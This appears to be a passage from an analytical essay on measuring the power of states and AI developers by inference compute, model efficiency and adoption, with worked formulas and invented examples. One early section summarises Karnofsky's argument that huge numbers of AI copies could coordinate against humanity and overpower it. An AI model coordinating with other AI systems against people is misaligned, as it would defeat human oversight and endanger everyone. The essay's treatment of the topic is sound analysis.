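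These figures describe how many copies the chips could run, but the number actually running also depends on demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage, because its rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Li and Bye are less sure, because selling only a fifth of the new capacity at current prices would bring in between 2.6 and 5.3 trillion dollars a year, whereas the leading developers' revenue will reach about 1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. The supply of chips determines how many copies run in a shortage, but in a glut the extra chips stand idle or do less valuable work. A measure of latent power should still count those chips, because their owner could put them to use later.

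## The case that compute is the population and industry of AI powers

Several writers conclude that the strength of AI powers, whether states, companies or groups of AI agents, will rest on inference compute, as the strength of states rested on population and industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the claim most directly. It argues that wealth and population used to underpin a state's influence, but that a large body of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". On this account, a state's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A state with idle chips resembles the United States of 1939, which had far more latent power than actual power.

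States have never been able to buy a population quickly. A government can admit migrants or pay parents to have more children, but a child takes about two decades to become a worker or a soldier. If chips can run AI workers, a rich state with few people can buy chips to supply the labour it lacks.

### Early arguments from the number of copies

An early version of the argument treated AI systems as a rival to humanity as a whole. Holden Karnofsky set it out in 2022 on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower them if there were enough copies. Adapting figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that the first model with human-level skills would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

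$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The computation used to train the model would be enough for the developer to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and might soon number in the billions.

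The total depends heavily on the assumed size of the training run. If the run were a thousandth as large and each copy needed the same compute, the developer could run only 300,000 copies. The calculation also counts only arithmetic and ignores memory limits. But even for smaller runs, training takes so much more computation than running a copy that anyone who can train a leading model can also run a great many copies of it.

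One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will balance one another. Karnofsky replies that this won't protect people if the AIs coordinate against them, in which case what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". This assumes that every copy would be on the same side, but we can't learn which side they would take by counting them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares such a population to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of a model running on the hardware that trained it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what a national security adviser would make of 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027. An adviser would ask about their intentions first, but their number and speed would make the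 question urgent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) focuses more on growth. It estimates that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of copies to grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year at most, so the paper concludes that the number of copies could grow 600 times as fast.

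Most of that growth comes from efficiency, and a chip count would capture only the factor of 2.5. Defenders of chip counts can reply that power is relative. If a tenfold gain in efficiency reaches every developer, it multiplies everyone's copies by ten and leaves their shares unchanged, so the ranking still depends on how many chips each side has. This is probably the best defence of counting hardware, but it holds only if efficiency gains spread quickly from one side to the other.

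### Population, wealth and industry

In this view, running copies of AI models take the place of population. They supply the labour, so a state or company with more of them can do more research, write more software and staff more operations at once. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, host Dwarkesh Patel suggests a rough conversion in which a gigawatt of computing power would sustain the equivalent of about a million white-collar workers if models could do whole jobs, which he thinks they are still far from doing.

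For AI powers, wealth becomes the ability to buy chips and supply them with electricity. The analyst Dylan Patel puts the cost of computing power at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. The company can spend the difference on more computing power and outbid buyers who earn less from it. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 gigawatts or less at the start of 2026 and will each have more than 5 by the end of the year, which is faster than any human population has ever grown from its own earnings.

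Money alone is not always enough to build up computing power, because chips need a building and a power supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the returns on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay would cost an American centre about 550 million dollars of its 10-billion-dollar lifetime value, more than the 441 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. On this view, a rich country with a congested grid therefore has less latent power than its GDP suggests. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power, well below its share of world output.

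Installed compute is the counterpart of industrial capacity, and its owner can use it for training, research or deployment. A data centre can train a new model one month and run an existing one the next, much as a steelworks could supply either railways or artillery. According to *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, a 2026 supplement to a paper on national AI capabilities, training takes up nearly 70 percent of AI data-centre capacity. If the rest runs finished models, a state that stopped all training in an emergency could run more than three times as many copies without buying more chips, though this would delay its next model.

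*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likens computing power to oil and steel production capacity because all three are useful in both the economy and war, scarce, concentrated in few hands and possible to control. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 percent. Almost all leading-edge chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States uses export controls to restrict a rival's supply of computing power, as the 1941 embargo restricted Japan's supply of oil.

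IAPS adds that computing power may become "directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor" over the coming decade or decades, as AI agents grow more reliable. This claim is more cautious than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Much of the evidence for it comes from training, where models built with more computation have scored better on tests for over a decade. That record shows that compute helps produce good models, but not that running more copies of a finished model gives a state more influence.

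IAPS also disputes the claim that DeepSeek-V3 proved chips matter less. The Chinese model matched GPT-4's performance at about a tenth of the training cost, but developers have generally used such savings to train larger models and serve more users, so their demand for chips has kept rising. Companies and governments also spend heavily to acquire chips and almost never give them up, which suggests they don't see scarcity as an advantage. This is good evidence that more compute is worth having, but it is harder to infer from it how far a rival with better methods can make up for having less.

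### Where copies differ from people

A new copy of an AI model has all the skills of the original as soon as its operator loads the weights, whereas people acquire skills slowly, through upbringing and school. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that this gives AI a source of increasing returns that human workers lack. A human economy gains from better ideas, but it cannot duplicate its best engineer. A developer has to train a model only once, however many copies it then runs. If its computing power doubles, it can use twice as much for training and still run twice as many copies. Each copy would be more capable, so output would more than double, provided the better model needs no more computing power to run. In that case, an index that simply added up chips would understate the leader's advantage.

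Operators can also reassign copies quickly by changing their instructions. Amodei notes that copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, with some groups specially trained for particular work. Switching to another model means copying a large file to the machines, which takes hours at most. American car makers, by contrast, needed months to retool for tanks and aircraft in 1942, and their workers had to learn new jobs.

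Beckley's objection to gross measures is somewhat weaker here, because idle copies need no food, schooling or pensions. Electricity is their nearest equivalent to subsistence, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its cost at less than 10 percent of an American AI data centre's revenue.

Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs about seven times as much per year as electricity. A state that lost access to new chips would still have most of its people ten years later, but its AI population would depend on old, inefficient and failing machines. In this respect, the supply of new chips resembles a birth rate, and a count of installed chips could badly overstate the prospects of a state under embargo.

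### Attempts to define a measure

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a measure of national power in agentic AI, meaning systems that can pursue complex goals on their own. They base it on air power. Training a model resembles designing an aircraft, and running it resembles flying the fleet. The measure has four parts:

- the computing power available to run AI agents, in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second)
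- the number of frontier models in the newest generation
- the number in the last three generations
- the number across all generations

The supplement, *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, converts chip counts into zettaFLOPS at a rate of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent, about twice what an H100 performs on ordinary one-byte arithmetic. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, has about 472,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.89 zettaFLOPS. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China has 0.67 zettaFLOPS.

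Agents can use very little of New Carlisle's 1.89 zettaFLOPS. The supplement assumes that inference hardware operates 40 percent of the time and that slow memory cuts its output to 10 percent of the theoretical rate. If 30 percent of New Carlisle's capacity goes to running models, that leaves 1.89 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.023 zettaFLOPS, little more than 1 percent of the total. These factors affect the ranking only if they vary from place to place. For example, a state that kept its inference chips busy 80 percent of the time would have twice the usable compute of a state that ran the same hardware 40 percent of the time.

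The comparison with aircraft partly undermines a simple count. Clancy and Naugle observe that a small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger second-generation fleet, so they count models as well as zettaFLOPS. But they don't explain how to combine the four numbers, which means the measure cannot rank two states if one has more computing power and the other has more models of the newest generation. The supplement also arbitrarily assumes that it takes five frontier models to reach a new generation.

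Clancy and Naugle call their measures "notional and qualitative only" and exclude gains in efficiency. They use a separate ratio for the share of a state's AI power that it controls itself. They checked one step of their calculations by using chip counts to estimate how long known models should have taken to train. The estimates ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported durations, with an average of 1.05. The conversion from chips to training time therefore works reasonably well, but the check doesn't test whether zettaFLOPS give a state power over others.

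A proposal from Stanford's Hazy Research group reduces everything to a single number. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, define gross domestic intelligence, or GDI, as the total output of intelligence that a nation can bring to bear:

$$\text{GDI} = \text{IPW} \times \min(P_A,\ P_C)$$

IPW, or intelligence per watt, is the amount of useful model behaviour that each watt yields at an acceptable speed. P_A is the electrical power a country can deliver to AI work, and P_C is the power all its chips would draw at full capacity. The formula takes the smaller of the two because AI work needs both chips and the electricity to run them.

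Suppose state A has an IPW of 3, 20 gigawatts of available electricity and chips that could draw 30. Its GDI is 3 × 20 = 60. State B has an IPW of 1, 50 gigawatts available and chips that could draw 15, so its GDI is 15. Another 10 gigawatts of electricity would raise A's GDI to 90 but leave B's at 15. Chips that could draw another 10 gigawatts would raise B's GDI to 25 but leave A's at 60. In November 2025, Dunnmon and colleagues judged that the United States was increasingly in A's position, short of electricity, and China in B's, short of chips. On those assumptions, the United States would gain more strength from new power stations, and China would gain more from chips.

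GDI has a firmer empirical basis than the zettaFLOPS measure, because researchers can test models on a set of questions and record how much electricity the models use. In a study of a million real queries, the intelligence per watt of small models running on personal devices rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for a factor of 1.7.

However, the result depends heavily on the questions being answered. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that using the AI chips already in American laptops and other devices would add 30 to 40 percent to the country's usable inference capacity and raise its GDI two- to fourfold. Both figures can hold only if intelligence per watt also rises by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, which it does because small models use little energy to answer easy questions. The estimate covers only chat and reasoning queries that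 take a single exchange. Few strategists would call a country twice as powerful because its laptops had taken over these queries, though it would save a good deal of electricity.

*Tokenpolitik* (2026), a paper by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, focuses on tokens, which it calls the "ultimate industrial output" of data centres and power grids. Jensen and Atalan expect the great power that generates tokens most effectively to hold the strongest position in a new international system. Measuring output rather than machinery is closer to the old indices, which counted tonnes of steel produced rather than furnaces. But a tonne of steel is much the same everywhere, whereas a token from a weak model may be worth far less than one from a strong model. Jensen and Atalan's historical cases also concern something other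 than output. For example, Britain bought 44 percent of the Suez Canal company in 1875 to gain influence over a route that its trade depended on, and the volume of shipping did not measure that influence.

### What would count against the view

None of these authors has compared computing power with the results of contests. Clancy and Naugle plan a computer simulation, but it would only show what follows from their assumptions. Dunnmon and colleagues define a quantity that others could test. Hendrycks and colleagues, IAPS and CSIS argue from history and current trends without proposing a formula or a test.

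The claim that compute is the population and industry of AI powers can be tested. When two AI-equipped sides compete, the side with more inference compute should win more often, and compute should predict the winner more often than GDP does. Changes in shares of computing power should also come before changes in influence. If influence changes first, compute is more likely to be a result of power than a source of it.

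A contest between the United States and China would help to test compute against CINC as a measure of power. The United States has 75 percent of the world's computing capacity and China has 15 percent, so the American compute ratio is 75/90, or 0.83. The American ratio from the 2007 CINC scores is only 0.42, which makes China the favourite. But Beckley's net-resources proxy favours the United States, as compute does, so an American success would not be evidence that compute is a better guide than wealth per head.

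China and the European Union would make a more useful pair. Their economies are of similar size at market exchange rates, but income per head in the Union is about three times China's, so the Union scores roughly three times as high on the net-resources proxy. China has about three times the Union's computing power. If China repeatedly prevailed over the Union in disputes where AI played a large part, that would support the compute view, though the Union's divided government could also explain it.

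On the compute view, Chinese influence should grow after the gap in computing power between the United States and China narrows. This timing is harder to test because changes in computing power and influence may not be easy to date. In an August 2026 interview with the newsletter Faster, Please!, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that the United States makes about 20 times as much computing power as China, and that the ratio could fall to eight by 2028. He added that the answer depends on whether one counts chips, the electricity they draw or the calculations they perform, so researchers would need to choose a unit before looking at the results.

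China already seems to have gained some influence through AI while it still has only a small share of the world's chips. CSIS reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are gaining users worldwide and that many American companies have begun experimenting with them. A defender of the view that compute is the basis of AI power could point out that those companies run the models on platforms based in the United States, so China supplies the weights but has no control over the machines.

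## The case that efficiency and model quality outweigh the size of the stock

A state could own a huge number of chips and still have little to use against a rival, because its models are weak or wasteful. It would resemble the populous, poor states that led Beckley to reject gross measures of power. On this view, an index that adds up chips has the same flaw as GDP and CINC. The side with more computing power left after running its AI systems is stronger, even if its total stock is smaller.

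### Gross and net compute

Beckley deducts the costs of production, welfare and security from a country's resources, and each has a rough counterpart for a stock of chips. The cost of production is the tokens and energy that a model uses to finish a task. Suppose that one attempt takes k tokens, checking the result takes v, and a share p of attempts succeed. If the operator repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the average number of tokens per finished task is

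$$K = \frac{k + v}{p}$$

A model that needs 200,000 tokens per attempt and 40,000 to check the result, and succeeds 80 percent of the time, uses an average of 300,000 tokens per finished task. A worse model that needs 400,000 tokens per attempt and 40,000 to check the result, and succeeds 40 percent of the time, uses 1.1 million. If two owners have the same chips, and those chips write tokens equally fast with either model, the owner of the better model finishes 3.7 times as many tasks and uses about a quarter of the energy on each, although the two owners are equal by chip count.

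The counterpart of welfare is the capacity an operator has committed to paying customers. Anthropic spent 8.9 billion dollars on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The comparison is loose because customers pay for the capacity they use, so a company that cut them off would free machines but lose the income it uses to buy more.

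The estimate of available compute depends even more on whether research counts as a fixed need. If only the customers' share counts as committed, more than two-thirds of Anthropic's compute was available for other purposes, but hardly any was if research counts too. The reason to count research is that a developer that stops it soon falls behind.

Operators use some of their computing capacity to protect the system and check its work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That work took a smaller share of the company's total compute, but the estimate leaves out any safety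 work outside research. Operators also run classifiers, small models that screen customers' requests for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives classifiers 4 percent of total compute in an invented example of a company's accounts. These shares are small, but they would grow quickly if a second model reviewed everything the first one did. A review that used as many tokens as the work itself would halve the stock's output.

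### Cheaper training and cheaper running

To compare stocks of inference compute, an analyst needs to know how much the compute required to run a model of a given ability has fallen. Most of the evidence is about the compute required for training instead.

The amount of compute needed to train a model to a given ability is hard to compare across years because models soon score close to the maximum on any benchmark, and researchers then move on to harder ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then related ability to training compute. Epoch AI's article of the same name reports that each year, developers need about a sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same ability.

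Other estimates of this rate differ widely. An earlier study by Ho and others found a threefold gain each year from 2012 to 2023 in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. For each level of ability, it tracks the model that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. In the LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient next to those. The sixfold rate is therefore probably a better guide to the gap between two competent rivals, while the higher rates reflect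 how much less compute a follower needs to match an inefficient leader's earlier results.

Much of the gain comes from better training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or only about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments left out private data and the later stages of training, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a commercial run uses. Some methods help more at larger scales, so small experiments understate their effect.

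Developers' records are consistent with the sixfold estimate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Karnofsky's 2022 calculation assumed 10,000 times as many for the first model with human-level skills. With the computing power he assumed each copy would need, 10²⁶ operations would run about 30,000 copies for a year, compared with 300 million in his calculation. As training becomes more efficient, being able to train a leading model becomes weaker evidence that a developer can also run a vast number of copies.

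Kaplan's figures also show that any adjustment for quality depends on the choice of test. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers, so an analyst who judged the models by their pretraining would have missed it.

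A sixfold yearly saving in the compute needed to train a model doesn't imply an equal saving in the compute needed to run it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. If developers reduce both equally to get the sixfold saving, each shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. The arithmetic needed to write a token depends mainly on the number of weights, so on this assumption it would also fall by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Developers can save more when running the model if they train a smaller one on more text, though this takes more compute in training. The saving can be smaller if they gain ability by having the model write long chains of reasoning before it answers.

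Prices seem to have fallen faster than that. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the fall in running costs at about tenfold a year. But prices include profit, so they can fall faster than the cost of running a model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost 10 dollars per million output tokens. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of ability and cost 4 dollars, equivalent to a 3.4-fold fall a year. If Epoch AI's guess about the two companies' margins is right, the cost of serving a million tokens fell only from about 5 dollars to 4. One pair of models can't settle the rate, and these prices don't reflect how many tokens each model needs for a task. Any rate between 2.4-fold and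 tenfold a year would be defensible.

### How far behind the followers are

Adjusting for quality also requires an estimate of how far one side's models trail the other's. The best public evidence compares open-weight models with the closed models that companies sell access to.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, a lag of 64 days is worth a factor of 1.37 in compute, and a lag of 93 days a factor of 1.58. A ranking based on these lags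 would therefore have moved by 15 percent in a month in which neither side changed its models or chips.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, and reports that the best open model costs 60 percent as much as the leading closed one. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, the gap would close in less than a year. But Raschka's longer series shows no steady narrowing. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

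The lag also depends on the field. In cybersecurity, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It can still do harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it broke into six versions of Firefox for about 1,000 dollars each. It did this by examining security patches that had not yet reached users and working out which flaws they fixed.

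All these lags are between publicly available models. Developers keep some models to themselves, sometimes for months, so the gap between the models two governments could use in a crisis might be larger or smaller.

### Two invented states

Quality-adjusted compute combines these quantities. It multiplies a stock of compute by a factor for how much its models achieve with each unit, and an analyst can then deduct the capacity that is already committed:

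$$Q = S \times r^{L} \times (1 - c)$$

Here S is the stock, r is the yearly gain in efficiency, L is the lead over the rival in years, and c is the committed share. L is zero for the side that is behind.

State A has 10 million H100-equivalents. State B has 5 million, but its models are six months ahead. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month lead multiplies B's effective stock by √6, or about 2.45, to about 12.2 million, which is more than A's. The two would be equal if B's lead were about 4.6 months, the time efficiency takes to double at that rate.

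If A has committed 30 percent of its capacity to customers and B 60 percent, A has 7 million left and B has 40 percent of 12.2 million, or 4.9 million, so A is ahead again.

| Efficiency gain per year | B's stock, adjusted for quality (A has 10 million) | B after commitments (A has 7 million) | Lead that offsets half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 7.8 million | 3.1 million | 9.3 months |
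| 3-fold | 8.7 million | 3.5 million | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 12.2 million | 4.9 million | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 15.8 million | 6.3 million | 3.6 months |
| 16-fold | 20 million | 8 million | 3 months |

B moves ahead of A only because the calculation applies a training rate to chips that run finished models. At 2.4-fold a year, the rate implied by splitting the savings equally, a six-month lead does not make up for having half the chips. At the tenfold rate for running costs, the same lead easily makes up for it. The efficiency view therefore depends on the rate of improvement in running models, which researchers have measured much less carefully than the rate for training.

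Whether A regains the lead depends on how much more of its capacity B has committed than A has. At sixfold a year, with 30 percent of A's capacity committed, B stays ahead unless it has committed more than 43 percent of its own. Anthropic's customers took less than a third of its compute, and if B's share were also 30 percent, B would lead by 8.6 million to 7 million. At rates above about 12-fold a year, B stays ahead even with 60 percent of its capacity committed.

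The formula also assumes that A can make up for worse models by running more copies, but more copies don't help with tasks that those models can't do at all.

Adjusting for model quality doesn't change the order of the two largest AI powers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. If Kimi's 93-day lag is typical of Chinese models, adjusting for quality at sixfold a year raises the ratio to about eleven to one. China would need models 13 months ahead of the American ones to draw level. Quality can reverse a ranking only if the side with better models isn't far behind in chips, and no developer has recently held a lead large enough to offset a difference of seven to one.

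### Leaks and the advantages of scale

A lead in quality lasts only until rivals catch up. If they take three months to match each advance, then with sixfold improvement a year the leader is ahead by a factor of at most about 1.6, which is less than A's two-to-one advantage in chips. In cybersecurity, where the lag is six to seven months, the factor is between 2.4 and 2.8, which is enough to outweigh A's advantage. The same leader could therefore be stronger than A in one field and weaker in another.

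If B published its weights, or A's spies stole them, A could run B's best model on twice as many chips the same day. Better data can spread almost as fast, because a rival that obtains an improved collection of text doesn't have to repeat the work of assembling it. Chips spread more slowly, because a rival has to buy them, house them and supply them with power. Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier with a fraction of the American stock of chips, so good models don't require the most hardware. But their success also suggests that American developers' lead in methods is less durable than their country's lead in chips.

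Once both sides have a method, it no longer helps B against A, and some methods even favour the side with more compute. In an example with made-up numbers from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design that activates only part of a model for each token saves 10 percent of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If B has only enough compute for the smaller runs, it gains less than A from the same published idea, even if B invented it.

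Compute also helps developers find efficient methods, because they have to test their ideas by training models. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress. In their model, when compute grows more slowly, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Because they assume the link between compute and algorithmic progress, this result isn't independent evidence for it.

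Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

The evaluator METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers.

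In the invented example, suppose that A and B have equal research labour and devote the same share of their chips to research. A has twice the research compute, so its methods improve 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If B's efficiency grows sixfold a year, A's grows nearly 12-fold, and B's advantage of 12.2 million to 10 million disappears in less than four months. To keep pace, B would need about 1.8 times as much research labour as A. B's better models might supply some of the extra labour, so the outcome depends on how much of the research they can do. The exponents are assumptions too, but in any formula where compute speeds up research, the side with the larger stock gets some advantage in how fast its methods improve.

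Finally, an owner can reassign compute that it has already committed to one use. Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours, according to Epoch AI, and a government could go much further in an emergency. Dean and Larsen propose moving compute in the opposite direction, from research to customers, to slow AI development. In their hypothetical accounts, research that makes models more capable falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and customers end up with 51 percent.

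If A and B each took back half of their committed capacity, A would have 8.5 million H100-equivalents and B would have the equivalent of 8.6 million, putting B very slightly ahead again. This would cause more disruption for B, which would be withdrawing 30 percent of its capacity from customers, compared with 15 percent for A. Many of those customers would be B's own companies, hospitals and public offices, whose work would suffer. But a measure of latent power should include capacity that a state could recall, even if doing so would be disruptive. The deduction for customers belongs in an estimate of what a state could use immediately.

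## The case that converting resources into usable strength decides outcomes

A state that recalled every chip from its customers could run more copies of its AI, but its ministries and armed forces would have to change how they operate before the copies were of much use, and its factories would have to build whatever the copies designed. Writers who stress this conversion see compute as latent power, like population. How much strength it yields depends on a state's institutions, how widely its firms and agencies use AI, and its capacity to make weapons and other goods. Souva's finding that a count of weapons predicted the winners of wars better than a measure of wealth gives this view some support, at least for short wars.

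### Traits that states already have

In *National Power After AI*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Daniels and Chang (2021) compare a major technology to a change in the environment. An ice age favours animals that already have thick fur, and railways favoured countries that already had the raw materials for steel. On this view, AI will benefit states that have traits they acquired for other reasons, such as many productive scientists and engineers.

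A new technology can also change how much the older components of power count. Daniels and Chang expect population to matter less as machines take over routine mental work, and scientific talent to matter more. If they are right, an index that takes its weights from past disputes, as Carroll and Kenkel's does, would become outdated as AI spread.

Daniels and Chang list compute among the new components of power, along with data, skilled people and organisations that have adapted to AI. They suggest that defence planners may come to count AI chips as they once counted potential recruits. But they doubt that any universal measure of power can work, and their examples show why counting recruits was never enough. Many European states had enough men to copy Napoleon's mass army but did not do so, even after his victories, because such an army threatened the hierarchy of their own forces. The US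 Air Force preferred bombers with crews and accepted intercontinental missiles only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. Compute can go unused for similar reasons. In 2021, much of the US government's own supercomputing hardware was specialised for work other than AI, and security rules made it hard for other agencies to use.

Japan is an example of a weaker state that converted its resources well. In 1938 it had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. Good conversion made Japan dangerous for several years but did not make up for the tenfold gap in output, and Japan lost the war partly because American shipyards could replace losses much faster. The theory that conversion decides outcomes is also hard to test, because after any war a historian can find some trait that the winner had and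 the loser lacked.

### Diffusion through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more specific theory of conversion for general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses in almost every industry. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest is the one that rises. Historians of rising powers have usually asked instead which country invented the technology or dominated the industries that made it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the American economy.

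In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) limited the argument to long-run economic growth and said it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. An intelligence agency can use a new model to break into networks without waiting for hospitals and farms to adopt it. Economic diffusion mainly affects strength ten or twenty years ahead, which is also the period for which measures of latent power are most useful.

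Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that a contest over diffusion disadvantages China, whereas many American commentators assume it favours China. He cites China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think institutions can ease such bottlenecks, for instance by finding safe ways to replace part of a trial with computer simulation. A government good at such reforms would get more from the same chips. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in their earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published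 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which cites the electric motor as one precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor until they rearranged the whole factory around it, which took decades.

A rough formula shows how much such a delay could cost. Suppose that a state needs D years to put new compute to use, and that its stock S grows g-fold a year. The compute it can use effectively today is then the stock it had D years ago:

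$$U = \frac{S}{g^{D}}$$

At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, a state that takes two years longer than its rival to put new chips to use gets 16% as much from the same number of chips. The American lead over China of about seven to one would disappear if American organisations took a little over two years longer than Chinese ones. Real organisations adopt technology gradually, so the formula exaggerates the penalty for those that find some use for new chips immediately, but short delays can still offset large leads while stocks grow this fast.

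### How far adoption has gone

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0 percent of American business establishments use AI and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months. In computing and publishing, more than 60 percent use it. An establishment is a single place of business, so a corner shop that uses AI for a few emails counts as much as a car plant that has reorganised around it.

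Profits are a stricter test. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people at companies around the world, conducted in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work, and 80 percent said it had made them more productive. But only 37 percent reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 percent both attributed at least 5 percent of profits to AI and called its effect significant.

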